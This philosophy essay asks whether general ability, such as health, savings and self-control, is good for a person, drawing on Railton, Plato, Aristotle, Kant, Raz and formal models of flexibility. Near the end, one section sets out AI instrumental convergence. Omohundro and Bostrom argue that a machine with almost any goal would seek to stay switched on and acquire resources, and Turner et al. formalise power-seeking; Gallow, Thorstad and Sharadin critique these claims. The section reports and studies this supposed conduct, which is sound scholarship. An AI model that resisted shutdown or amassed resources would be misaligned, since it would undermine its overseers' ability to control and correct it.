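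Street's main argument for her view comes from evolution. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, such as the survival of their children. Suppose there are truths about what is valuable that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If selection had nothing to do with these truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them. If selection favored ancestors who could detect them, we need to explain how detecting them helped. Street thinks it is simpler to say that parents who felt they should feed their children had more descendants. She concludes that things are valuable for us because we value them, and that people share many reasons because they share a human nature. Hopster (2017) builds on her view to explain how morality could be objective even though it depends on our attitudes.

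Street also imagines other communities whose word "good" refers to something different, and says that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes makes one community's use better than another's. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) supports the philosopher Timothy Williamson's reply that both communities could still be stating truths that don't depend on their minds. That seems correct, but it doesn't settle what to do. The builder and the stage designer can agree on every fact about rafters, but to decide how to build, each still needs to know whether they want the roof to fall.

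### Lonnie's glass of milk

Desire theories of well-being apply the same idea to what is good for a person. If well-being is simply getting what one wants, being better able to get it is good for a person almost by definition, as step 3 of the argument from usefulness requires. But this simple version counts too many desires. In another of Parfit's examples, someone meets a sick stranger, hopes she will recover, and never learns that she did. Her recovery fulfills the hope but doesn't seem to make the person who had it any better off. Many desire theorists therefore count only desires about one's own life.

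A person's desires about their own life can also rest on ignorance. Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels miserable while traveling abroad and craves a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. He is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels. Milk would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse, while clear fluids would soon help him.

Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances, has a perfect imagination, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. Railton then asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place. Presumably he would want to want clear fluids. What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself as he is now may be different, because he already knows everything in a phrase book or a doctor's advice, while Lonnie may need both.

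On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts such as his dehydration and the effects of milk, not because Lonnie-Plus would use those facts to conclude that they are good for him. Lonnie and everyone he asks could therefore be wrong about what is good for him. The claim is still relative to Lonnie, because a traveler in a different condition might be better off with milk. Similarly, whether a shoe fits depends on who wears it but is not a matter of opinion.

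Railton adds that a person's good can help explain what happens to them. Tad, a traveler in the same condition as Lonnie, wants clear fluids, drinks them and soon feels better. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he notices a familiar 7-Up sign, drinks several bottles and wakes up the next morning feeling much better. After a few more trips like this, he may come to want clear drinks whenever he feels ill abroad, without ever learning why they help. Railton thinks people often learn what is good for them this way, and that humans would not have lasted long if they didn't. But he warns that a culture can teach people to want things that are bad for them.

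In the gambler's case, Gambler-Plus knows the odds, the debts, and what a settled life would feel like to someone with the gambler's temperament. He would probably want the gambler to stop. If so, self-control is good for the gambler even if he sees no use for it now. This advice has more authority than it would if it depended only on his present goals, but it is still conditional on what he would want if he were fully informed. Railton doesn't assume that everyone has the same basic interests, and he doubts that any one kind of life suits everyone, so the Plus version of a different gambler might tell him to keep playing.

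Railton's account may also support general ability less than one would expect. Unlike the parents in Kant's example, Planner-Plus may know the future, including whether the planner will ever run for office. If the planner never will, the ability to win an election may be good for her only because it reassures her.

### Learning to want little

Suppose a woman has ten goals and can achieve five of them. She could gain the ability to achieve the other five, or she could stop wanting them. If well-being is the share of her goals that she achieves, she gets a perfect score either way.

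A desire theorist could instead count the goals a person achieves, so that she achieves ten if she gains ability but only five if she cuts her goals. But then it would be good for people to acquire new desires that are easy to satisfy. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves you each morning with a strong desire for another dose, which you can always have for free. You would satisfy 365 extra desires a year and seem no better off. Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's life as a whole, since most people would not choose a life of addiction. That solves the drug case but doesn't help with someone who has come to want a small life as a whole.

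The Stoics advised people to want less. Epictetus taught them to want only what depends on them, namely their own judgments and choices. When a thief took his iron lamp, he told himself that he would find a clay one the next day. Someone with so few desires is hard to frustrate, even for a tyrant. But Epictetus would not have approved of someone who wanted only cheap wine and always had enough of it. He thought that good character was the only real good for anyone, whatever they wanted, and that health and money were at most worth choosing when available. His case for wanting less therefore rests on a claim about what is good regardless of a person's goals, and followers of Hume reject that claim.

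Amartya Sen thought it was a mistake to judge lives by satisfaction, because some people have learned to expect little. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen thought fewer widows reported poor health because they had learned not to treat it as worth complaining about. The survey covered health, not goals, but someone who has stopped complaining might also stop wanting anything better.

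In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compared such people to the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox's preferences change because the grapes are out of reach, and he doesn't notice the change. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself, as Epictetus did, to want different things, and he objected only to the fox's way of adapting. On this test, the monk is more like Epictetus if he chose his vow while other lives were open to him. If he grew up in the abbey and never had another choice, he may be more like the fox.

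General ability includes the ability to achieve goals that a person doesn't have, which answers part of the complaint. Isaiah Berlin first described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. He later saw that, by this definition, a slave could become free by giving up his desires, so he proposed counting how many doors are open to a person, whether or not they want to go through them. General ability works the same way. A widow's general ability doesn't rise when she stops hoping for good health, because she can't do anything she couldn't do before.

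But the monk's general ability is low too, and his life doesn't seem bad in the same way. To distinguish the two cases, we have to know how each of them came to want so little, which a measure of ability can't show. We also have to explain why lacking an option matters to someone who would never take it. Followers of Hume can say that she might want it later, or that she would want it now if she knew what it was like. Widow-Plus knows what it is like to be well and to have others care whether she is, so she would probably want much more for the widow than the widow wants for herself. But if hardship has changed the widow so deeply that even full information would leave her content, Railton's account gives us no grounds to say that her life is bad for her. We could say only that we want more for her, which would not satisfy Sen.

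### Whether reasons for belief are conditional too

A roulette player believes that red is due because the last six spins came up black. Earlier spins don't affect the next one, so he seems to have a reason to give up this belief whatever his goals are. In *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons*, Cosker-Rowland credits Terence Cuneo with using reasons of this kind against people who deny that any reasons for action hold whatever a person's goals are. The argument assumes that if there are no such reasons for action, there are none for belief either, which *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018) calls the Parity Premise. This argument is awkward for followers of Hume because they presumably think that we have reason to believe their view.

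Cowie (2016) argues in *Good news for moral error theorists* that the analogy with belief fails. Das (2017) replies in *Bad News for Moral Error Theorists* that there is a strong case for treating the two kinds of reason alike. One possible difference is that belief has its own standard. Horst defends the view that the nature of believing gives rise to a standard of correctness in *In Defense of Constitutivism About Epistemic Normativity*. The roulette player takes it to be true that red is due, so he can't treat evidence that it is false as irrelevant to his belief. He can more easily admit that gambling makes people poor and still want to gamble. But Smith and Katsafanas think that action also has its own standard, so they would not accept this as a difference.

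Other philosophers accept that reasons for belief are conditional. Railton treats forming beliefs as one activity among others, which we have reason to do in a particular way only if it serves our ends. He distinguishes this from whether a belief is well supported, which depends on how reliable the method behind it is. The roulette player's belief is badly supported no matter what he wants, but whether he has reason to care about that depends on his goals.

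Street has also argued that our attitudes are the source of reasons for belief, although *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) disputes her argument. Guardo points out that Street's view has an odd consequence for an imagined woman, Shannon, who usually draws the conclusions her evidence supports but thinks she shouldn't when a conclusion would make her severely depressed. On that view, Shannon may have no reason to accept Street's own argument. Guardo doesn't think this matters much, because the philosophers who actually disagree with Street accept ordinary standards of evidence.

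Accepting the rule that people should take the means to their ends can't be just another desire, because someone who never took the means to what he wanted wouldn't act on that desire either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Dreier infers that accepting the rule is a condition of responding to reasons at all, and that all ultimate reasons are therefore instrumental. The encyclopedia questions the second step, because even if everyone who has reasons may need to be disposed to take means to ends, it doesn't follow that all their reasons come from their ends.

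If reasons for belief are conditional on a person's goals, being conditional is not much of a defect. People don't treat astronomy as a matter of taste just because someone with no interest in the truth might have no reason to accept it. Advice about how to live could be conditional and still be about as solid as astronomy. But astronomers share the goal of knowing where the planets are, whereas the planner and the monk have different goals for their lives.

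## The view that means are worth only what their ends are worth

Followers of Hume take a person's goals as given and ask what would serve them. Philosophers in an older tradition agree that a means gets its worth from its end, but they think only some ends are worth having. On their view, savings are good for a woman if she will spend them on something worthwhile, and otherwise are useless or worse.

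Suppose two retired women have the same health, savings and self-control. One teaches deaf children to read. The other sends anonymous letters to grieving families, telling them the death was their fault. Nearly everyone would say that the teacher lives better, but comparing the two women's abilities would not show this, because their abilities are the same. If the letter writer's savings doubled and her arthritis were cured, she would be better placed to achieve almost any goal. But if she used her new ability only to write more letters, it is hard to see how her life would have improved.

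### Plato on wealth without wisdom

Plato made a similar point in the *Euthydemus*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2* (1924). Socrates and a boy named Cleinias start from a list of things people usually consider good, such as wealth, health and beauty. Socrates points out that a carpenter gets no benefit from tools and timber unless he builds something. He adds that leaving a thing unused does neither harm nor good, but using it wrongly does harm. A carpenter uses wood rightly because he knows carpentry, and Socrates thinks people likewise need knowledge to use wealth and health rightly.

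Socrates then asks whether a person with no sense is better off having and doing a lot or a little. Such a person will make fewer mistakes by doing less, and people do less when they are poor, weak or slow. Even cowardice would help, because a coward attempts less than someone brave and self-controlled. He concludes that supposed goods such as wealth, strength and courage are "greater evils than their opposites" when ignorance guides them, because they enable a person to do more.

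If this is right, step 3 of the argument from usefulness is false for fools. An inheritance, for example, would let the gambler play for higher stakes and borrow more. But Socrates seems to exaggerate. A foolish man still has to eat, and if he is too weak to cook, he may starve without making any mistakes. Socrates' advice works only for people who do more harm than good when they act, and most foolish people probably manage their meals and friendships well enough.

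In Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's 1925 translation), Socrates applies the idea to power. Polus, a young admirer of orators, says that orators are like despots because they can have anyone they please killed or exiled, and he agrees that power is good for whoever has it. Socrates replies that orators and despots have the least power of anyone in their cities. People who take medicine wish for health, not for the unpleasant dose, he says, and merchants make dangerous voyages only for the sake of wealth. A despot likewise has a man killed because he expects some good to come of it. If the killing is really bad for the despot, he has done what he thought best but not what he wished.

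Polus calls this monstrous, and in Plato's next exchange he suggests that Socrates would secretly envy a man who could have people killed. His reaction is understandable, because a despot who wanted his rival dead and never regrets the killing seems to have got what he wished for. To deny this, Socrates needs the claim that everyone wishes for what is really good, whatever they believe is good. That claim is plausible for some mistakes, such as that of Railton's traveler, who craved milk but needed clear fluids. But the despot may have made no mistake that better information would correct.

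Polus could also have given up his claim that power is always good for whoever has it. Defenders of general ability face the same choice. If the ability to achieve one's goals includes knowing which goals are good, it may well be good for everyone, but then nobody can measure it without a theory of good goals. If it doesn't, defenders have to admit that it could be bad for some people.

### Clever villains

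Aristotle's *Rhetoric* lists usefulness among the standard grounds for arguing that one thing is better than another. By this argument, something is better if it serves more purposes, which he says is why people commonly rank wealth and health so highly. In an earlier passage (given in several translations by the quotation collection WIST), he warns that every good except virtue can do harm, and that the most useful goods can do the most harm.

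In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but otherwise it is "mere smartness." Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good character, because wickedness makes people misjudge which goals to pursue.

The loan shark who holds the gambler's debts is sober and patient, and he can tell to within a few dollars how much a frightened man can raise by Friday. Aristotle says that a bad man who reasons like this has deliberated correctly but "will have got for himself a great evil." On this view, each success leaves the loan shark worse off, so step 3 is false for him too. Aristotle can say this because he thinks living well consists largely in acting well. A follower of Hume would answer that the loan shark is not worse off, since he wanted the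 money and got it.

Kant also thought that self-control and calm deliberation can become very bad. He wrote that "the coolness of a villain" makes him more dangerous and also "more abominable in our eyes." Being more abominable is a judgment of the villain himself, apart from the danger he poses to others. Many people would think worse of a loan shark who calmly plans a beating than of one who beats someone in a fit of temper.

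Coolness need not be bad for the loan shark. Kant says that an impartial observer could never enjoy watching someone without a trace of good will prosper without interruption, which assumes that such a person can prosper. Kant can therefore accept that coolness makes the loan shark richer and more contented. But he would reject step 5, because building up coolness doesn't make a villain's way of living any better.

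Kant also held that a good will keeps its full worth even if bad luck prevents it from achieving anything. This may be true of a person's moral character. But a doctor who works for forty years without the drugs her patients need would surely say that her life had gone worse than it might have, even if she was as good a person as any doctor who had them. So ability seems to matter a great deal to people whose ends are good.

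### Reasons that come from what is worth doing

The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz gave a modern version of the view in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005). He thought some things are worth doing for their own sake, such as listening to a beautiful piece of music or canoeing down the Colorado River. If someone has a reason to do such a thing, and no stronger reason defeats it, they also have a reason to carry out one of the plans that would make it possible. Raz called this the facilitative principle. For example, if someone has good reason to be in Oxford, they have reason to drive there, take the train, or ask a friend for a lift, but not to do all three.

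The principle applies whether or not the end is one of the person's own goals. Raz imagines Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child even though feeding him isn't one of her goals, and it would be strange to say that she has no reason to buy the food. Raz thinks the principle also applies to things that Annabel could reasonably leave undone. If she could spend her free time reading either a Conrad novel or a Hardy novel, she has some reason to get hold of each.

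Raz accepts that goals can affect a person's reasons, but only if those goals are worth having to begin with. Someone trying to run a marathon every day in August has a much stronger reason to run one on August 20 than someone who is just curious about what it feels like. By contrast, a man who decides to poison someone does not gain a reason to buy poison.

If Raz is right, step 3 should be that a thing is useful when it helps a person do something worth doing. But the facilitative principle can't establish this by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can accept principles of this kind while disagreeing about where reasons for ends come from. A follower of Hume can agree that reasons pass from ends to means and still hold that all reasons begin with desires. Raz's case against that view depends on the examples of Annabel and the poisoner. Few people would want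 to say that Annabel has no reason to feed her child, but anyone willing to say so can resist his case.

White, in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, thinks this kind of view pays too little attention to what people intend. Suppose White could spend the afternoon with a friend who lives north of the river or at a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both are worth doing, but there is time for only one. If White is going to the exhibition, crossing the river would be pointless, even though it is necessary for something worthwhile. White concludes that people have reason to take a means only for the sake of the end it serves. Raz partly agrees, suggesting in a footnote that nobody has a reason to prepare for something they are certain not to do.

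### Reasons made from nothing

If adopting a goal gave people a reason to take the means to it, they could create reasons just by making up their minds. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. White gives the example of deciding, for no good reason, to turn every square tile on a bathroom floor by ninety degrees, which would leave the floor looking and working as it did before. The job consists of tearing up the tiles, turning them and sticking them down again. If the decision created a reason to take each step, it would create a reason to take all of them, and so a reason to turn the tiles.

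One reply is that the decision does create a reason, but a very weak one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think a reason for doing something terrible sounds odd to mention only because other reasons vastly outweigh it. But White has an argument that applies to weak reasons too. A person choosing between two goals should consider what each would require. If choosing a goal strengthened the reasons for taking the means to it, the choice would also strengthen the case for the goal, and a bad choice would help to justify itself. The gambler could cite his decision to bet tonight as a reason to sell his watch, and then say that betting makes more sense now that he has a reason to raise the money.

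Still, something is wrong with a person who keeps a goal and refuses to take the only means to it. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* gives the example of someone who intends to ride a rollercoaster, knows that this requires standing in line, and does not intend to stand in line. We can't conclude that this person ought to stand in line, since they may have promised to be somewhere else. Many philosophers therefore say that rationality forbids only the combination, so the person can comply either by deciding to stand in line or by giving up the ride.

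This reply avoids bootstrapping, but it also removes much of what the argument from usefulness needs. The gambler intends to repay his debts but keeps gambling. He could become consistent either by staying at home or by giving up his intention to repay. A rule that treats both solutions as equally good does not support the claim that he would live better with more self-control.

Raz doubts that the reply avoids bootstrapping. If I have a reason either to drop my goal or to take the means, then taking the means is one way of doing what I have reason to do, so I seem to have a reason to take them. The poisoner would then have a reason to buy poison. Kolodny asks what reason people have to be consistent. Consistent people may achieve more of what they should over a lifetime, but that is a reason to have the habit of consistency, not to follow it every time. As Way reports, Kolodny finds it "outlandish"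 to put a tidy mind alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge as something worth having for its own sake. Way responds by giving up the claim that people always ought to be consistent, and tries to explain what rationality requires in terms of what people ought to do relative to their beliefs.

Raz thinks that people who fail to take the means to their ends are malfunctioning. A poisoner who keeps putting off buying the poison has something wrong with him, even though everyone should be glad of the delay. Similarly, a getaway car that won't start is faulty, even if the fault prevents a robbery. Raz thinks that being able to act effectively is valuable, but that the value of a capacity lies in having the option to use it and in using it. Using it effectively doesn't guarantee a good result.

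Sylvan reports that most philosophers now see Raz's objections as part of a wider doubt about whether people have reason to be consistent at all. Sylvan goes further than Raz and argues that much of what looks like choosing a means to an end is something else. For example, when someone knocks and waits before entering a housemate's room, knocking is what respecting her privacy amounts to at that moment, rather than a means of producing a quantity of respect. If a large part of living well is like this, general ability matters less than the argument from usefulness suggests, because most people already have the abilities that such acts require.

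### The radio man and the grass counter

Warren Quinn, whose view of practical rationality Foot later adopted, described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that his actions are not reflexes, since he would stay out of a room if he believed its radios were wired to explosives. Quinn thought the man's strange state might explain what he does but "does not make the act sensible." A master key to an apartment building would let this man turn on hundreds of radios. If being able to do what one is disposed to do were good in itself, the key would benefit him greatly.

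Smithies and Weiss agree that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios. If he stopped to ask what he was doing, he would find nothing in its favor. He doesn't enjoy it or feel drawn to it. They think that desires give people reasons only because desires are dispositions to feel attracted to some things and averse to others, and the radio man has no such feelings about radios. On this explanation, a person's ends must appeal to them to matter, but don't have to be worthwhile. The gambler is strongly attracted to the next bet, so he would have some reason to place it.

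Rawls's man who counts blades of grass is a better test, because he loves counting grass. He appears in a section of *A Theory of Justice* on Rawls's Aristotelian Principle, which says that people generally enjoy using their trained abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities become more complex. The grass counter is an exception, since he does difficult mathematics for a living but takes no pleasure in it. Rawls still thought that counting grass was good for him.

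Critics who think that ends must be worthwhile see his life as largely wasted. They can add that his general ability may be as high as the planner's. He is intelligent and solvent, he finishes what he starts, and with different interests he could have been an excellent teacher or engineer. So if something is wrong with his life, it must be what he does with his ability.

A man who spends his evenings counting grass is happy and harms nobody, so it isn't obvious that anything is wrong with how he lives. To show that he should have spent those evenings on mathematics, a critic would have to explain why proving theorems is worth more than counting grass, and Hurka's measures of achievement don't reliably give that result. Raz doesn't explain it either, because he assumes that some activities are valuable and asks what follows.

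### Ability as a hedge

A defender of general ability can accept that means are worth only what their ends are worth and still recommend health, savings and self-control. As Buchanan argued in defending Rawls, people can be wrong about what is worth pursuing. Someone who can pursue many different ends is less likely to find out at fifty that she cannot achieve the best ones.

Raz's own theory leaves room for this. He imagines a woman called Betty, who is choosing where to live. Modern dance is the only cultural activity she regularly takes an interest in, but she picks a large city because it offers many others. Raz thinks her choice makes sense whatever her present goals are. The philosopher Ulrike Heuer suggested to him that Betty simply has a reason to make sure she will have the means if she adopts new ends. Raz thought this was nearly right, but he added that Betty doesn't need the goal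 of finding new goals, because it is enough that the city will help her act on good reasons she hasn't yet considered.

A calculation shows when the hedge works. Suppose a person will choose one goal, and each goal open to her has an independent 50 percent chance of being worthwhile. A perfect judge chooses a worthwhile goal whenever one is open to her, while a terrible judge chooses a worthless goal whenever she can. The table gives the chance that each judge, and someone who picks at random, ends up with a worthwhile goal.

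| Goals within reach | Perfect judge | Random choice | Terrible judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% | 3% |

For the perfect judge, going from one goal to three adds 37.5 points, while going from three to five adds fewer than ten. If each new ability takes years to acquire, she might do better to stop at three and start pursuing one of those goals. The random chooser gains nothing from more goals within reach, and the terrible judge is better off with fewer, as Socrates told Cleinias.

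Most people are probably somewhere between the perfect judge and the random chooser. They try things, notice which ones disappoint them, and learn from other people's lives. For them the hedge is worth having even without a complete theory of which ends are good, as long as a fair number of the goals within reach are worthwhile and people are more likely to choose those than the others. These conditions seem enough to recommend the planner's savings and self-control to a typical twenty-year-old.

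The loan shark is a harder case. Suppose he has a bad heart, and an operation would give him ten more vigorous years. He will probably spend them frightening people, but he might reform, and then he would need his health to make amends. Say the operation would add ten units to the value of his life if he reformed and subtract five if he did not. It would then be a good bet only if the chance of reform were more than one in three. Aristotle would insist on the subtraction, because he thought succeeding at something evil is bad for the person who succeeds. A follower of Hume might count a gain instead, since the loan shark would be getting what he wants. The operation would then be good for him however unlikely he was to reform.

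Neither calculation includes the people he would hurt, who have strong reasons to hope he stays weak. It is also hard to find an ability that would be safer to give him than health. If he better understood how his debtors feel, he might be ashamed enough to stop, but he would also know exactly what to threaten them with.

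## Whether ability across all goals can be measured

The argument for ability as a hedge depends on our being able to tell who can achieve more goals. This is easy when one person can do everything another can and more. But the planner and the monk can each do things the other can't. Economists, and more recently philosophers who study artificial intelligence, have looked for a definition of "more able to achieve goals in general" that settles such comparisons without requiring us to decide first which goals matter.

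### Ahead on every goal

One position dominates another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for some. Suppose we score four people from 0 to 10 on how well placed they are to achieve each of five goals. One is a surgeon who earns a great deal and is on call most nights.

| Goal | Gambler | Planner | Monk | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising children | 2 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Writing a novel | 1 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
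| Winning office | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Contemplation | 2 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Helping the poor | 1 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The planner dominates the gambler, but none of the other five pairs can be ranked by dominance. The surgeon is far ahead of the gambler on three goals and slightly ahead on a fourth, but doesn't dominate him because the gambler has a little more time to himself. The monk doesn't dominate the gambler either, because the gambler has some chance of raising children and the monk has none.

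Adding goals makes dominance rarer. If each row were a coin toss, one of two people would be ahead in all five rows one time in 16, and with ten rows, one time in 512. Dominance is more common than this in real lives, because someone who is seriously ill does worse at nearly everything. But a single exception breaks dominance, and exceptions are easy to invent. If we add the goal of having spent one's whole youth in casinos, the planner no longer dominates the gambler.

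### Counting options

A simple way to rank everyone is to count what each person can do. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) called this a "naive principle," but they showed that anyone who accepts three harmless-sounding assumptions has to rank sets of options by how many they contain. The first is that people with only one option each are equally free. The second is that having two options gives more freedom than having just one of them. The third is that giving two people the same new option doesn't change how they compare.

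Suppose Anna can only be a nurse and Ben can only be a carpenter. They are equally free, and they remain so if we offer both of them a place at law school. We can repeat such steps, exchanging one option for another, to show that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. The assumption about having two options then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

The results are absurd. A prisoner who can borrow any of forty paperbacks counts as freer than a woman who can become a nurse, a carpenter or a lawyer. A choice between hanging and the firing squad counts as giving as much freedom as a choice between two careers. The assumption about new options seems to cause the paperback problem. If Anna can only teach in Leeds and Ben can only be a carpenter, offering them both a teaching job in York gives Ben a real alternative but adds very little for Anna.

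We could try giving similar options less weight, but then we have to decide which options are similar, and that depends on a person's goals. Teaching in Leeds is nearly the same as teaching in York for someone who just wants to teach, but not for someone who wants to be near their dying mother in York.

### Weighing future tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. He assumed that a set is always at least as good as any part of it, and allowed that a combined set might be better than either part. Kraus and Sagi give the example of someone who prefers having both *a* and *b* available to having only *a* or only *b*. If she were sure she would want *a*, adding *b* would be worth nothing to her. Kreps proved that such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her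 future tastes.

We can write the value of a set *M* as follows, where each *s* is a taste she might have later, *w* is its weight, and *u* is how much she would value an option if she had that taste:

V(M) = Σₛ wₛ × (the highest uₛ(x) for any option x in M)

Suppose a young man is choosing between a town and an abbey. He may come to prefer company or solitude.

| Option | Value if he prefers company | Value if he prefers solitude |
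|---|---|---|
| Town: raise children | 10 | 3 |
| Town: run for office | 8 | 1 |
| Abbey: write | 4 | 8 |
| Abbey: contemplate | 2 | 9 |

If he gives company a weight of 0.7 and solitude 0.3, the town is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9, and the abbey is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5. If he reverses the weights, the town is worth 5.1 and the abbey 7.5. If he weights them equally, both places are worth 6.5.

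This method avoids the problem with the paperbacks. An option counts only if it would be best for some taste, so running for office adds nothing to the town. But the ranking now depends on the weights. Using the formula to measure general ability would require weighting every goal a person might have, which is very close to deciding which goals matter.

The weights are also difficult to learn from people's choices. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that models like Kreps's cannot separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. The young man may think he has a 30 percent chance of valuing contemplation at 9, or a 60 percent chance of valuing it at 4.5. Both contribute 2.7 to the sum, so his choice between the town and the abbey could be the same.

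### Means that serve almost any goal

Artificial intelligence researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to predict what a machine would do without knowing its goal. In 2008, Omohundro gave an early answer by listing drives such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in 2012 into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals share many of the same means. He also thought that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would still have reason to stay switched on and collect computers. The parents Kant described reasoned the same way about their children, though they were hopeful about the result, while Bostrom was worried.

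Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes two claims that Bostrom conflated. The first is that having certain things would help with most goals, and the second is that it would be rational to pursue them. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't likely to try to make a billion dollars, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that people also pass up useful things because of what else they value, which is why Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank. Step 3 of the argument from usefulness relies only on the first claim. Step 5 recommends a way of living, so it also depends on what people must give up to build up health, savings and skill.

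Even the claim about having is unclear until we know what it means to promote a goal. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but whether it does depends on what we compare the action with. Sharadin tests several answers with the example of Artie, who wants a job at Princeton.

Comparing an action with doing nothing doesn't work when doing nothing is the way to achieve the goal. Suppose Artie will get the job unless he sends another message, which would ruin his chances. Doing nothing gets him the job, but it can't be more likely to succeed than itself. Comparing writing to the department chair with not writing to the chair has a different problem. If Artie would otherwise write to the dean, and either letter would guarantee him the job, writing to the chair doesn't raise his chances.

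Finally, we might compare Artie's chances before and after he acts. Suppose he now has the job and wants tenure. He will probably publish regularly, so his chance of tenure is already about 91 percent. Publishing only occasionally would lower it to 75 percent. On this test, publishing occasionally works against his goal, even though publishing nothing would leave him almost no chance.

Sharadin's solution is to compare each action with a particular alternative. Occasional publishing promotes the goal of getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. The choice of alternative can make a reason seem much more impressive than it is. For example, cooking and eating people would serve a man named Brett's goals better than cooking and eating poison, almost whatever those goals are. This should not worry anyone unless Brett is likely to face that choice.

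The claim that savings help with nearly any goal is incomplete in the same way. Having savings instead of debts helps with most things the planner might want, but having a million dollars instead of a moderate sum helps with far fewer. Sharadin points out that someone who wants a stick of gum needs only a dollar, and someone who wants to stay middle class has reason to avoid the million. The comparison between the planner and the gambler is therefore fairly safe, but it gives the planner no general reason to keep saving.

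Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it more closely. If someone wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, each grain counted brings the world closer to that goal. This account helps the argument from usefulness even less. A would-be novelist who saves a year's rent has not yet made the world any more like one that contains her novel. We can explain why the money matters only by going back to her chances of writing the book.

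### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea of general usefulness into a measure. They defined an agent's power in a given situation as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. In their notation:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most value the agent could collect from situation *s* onward if it had goal *R* and made no mistakes. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the value of already being in *s*, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

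Suppose each situation gets a random value between 0 and 1. Someone who can never leave one situation has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random number. Someone who can choose either of two situations and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With three situations to choose from, power is 3/4, and each extra option adds less than the one before.

The measure is very similar to Kreps's sum, with goals in place of tastes, and it has the same weakness. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if every goal under consideration favored a certain dead end, that dead end would have the most power. So they looked for results that hold for most ways of assigning goals. They took any distribution of goals and shuffled which situations get which values. If the options in one situation include a relabeled copy of the options in another, at least as many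 shuffles favor the first situation as the second.

Suppose a man will end up in the abbey or in one of two careers in town, and he cares about only one of these three lives. Going to town is the better choice for two of the three possible preferences. By similar reasoning, Turner and colleagues concluded that keeping options open is better for most goals. In the video game Pac-Man, staying alive is better for most goals a player could have, including many unrelated to the score, because a dead player can reach only the final screen.

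Thorstad doubts that such theorems tell us much about real agents. One objection involves an imaginary place called Dreamland, which has many rooms but no exit. In each room, an agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough rooms, the theorem implies that most goals favor going there, even though staying there differs very little from being switched off. A defender can reply that any sensible agent would value the rooms about equally. But then we can't learn much from counting situations until we know which differences between them matter, since anyone could make the abbey the more powerful place by listing a thousand prayers as separate outcomes.

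Thorstad also objects that the number of shuffles favoring an act doesn't show how likely someone is to do it. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values would make him want to rob her, but that doesn't show he could easily have been a robber. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most shuffles would favor a crime, but the man would be no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that some assignments of goals may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to give machines good ones.

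This second objection matters less if we only want to measure ability, not predict behavior, since people can do things they would never want to do. But it is still relevant to the weights, because a measure that counts every shuffle equally gives robbing old ladies as much weight as helping them.

### What random desires favor

Gallow also asks what an agent with random desires would choose, but lets those desires concern everything about how events unfold, including the agent's own actions. The imagined agent, Sia, is perfectly rational. How much she likes each possible course of events is random, with the same average for all of them. She is as likely to like a given course of events more than that average by some amount as to like it less by the same amount, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes the others.

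In a single decision between any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. This counts against the hope that random goals would favor the planner. If we offer Sia a choice between the planner's whole life and the gambler's, each described as a course of events, she is equally likely to prefer either, since what she wants most might be to end up broke at a roulette table.

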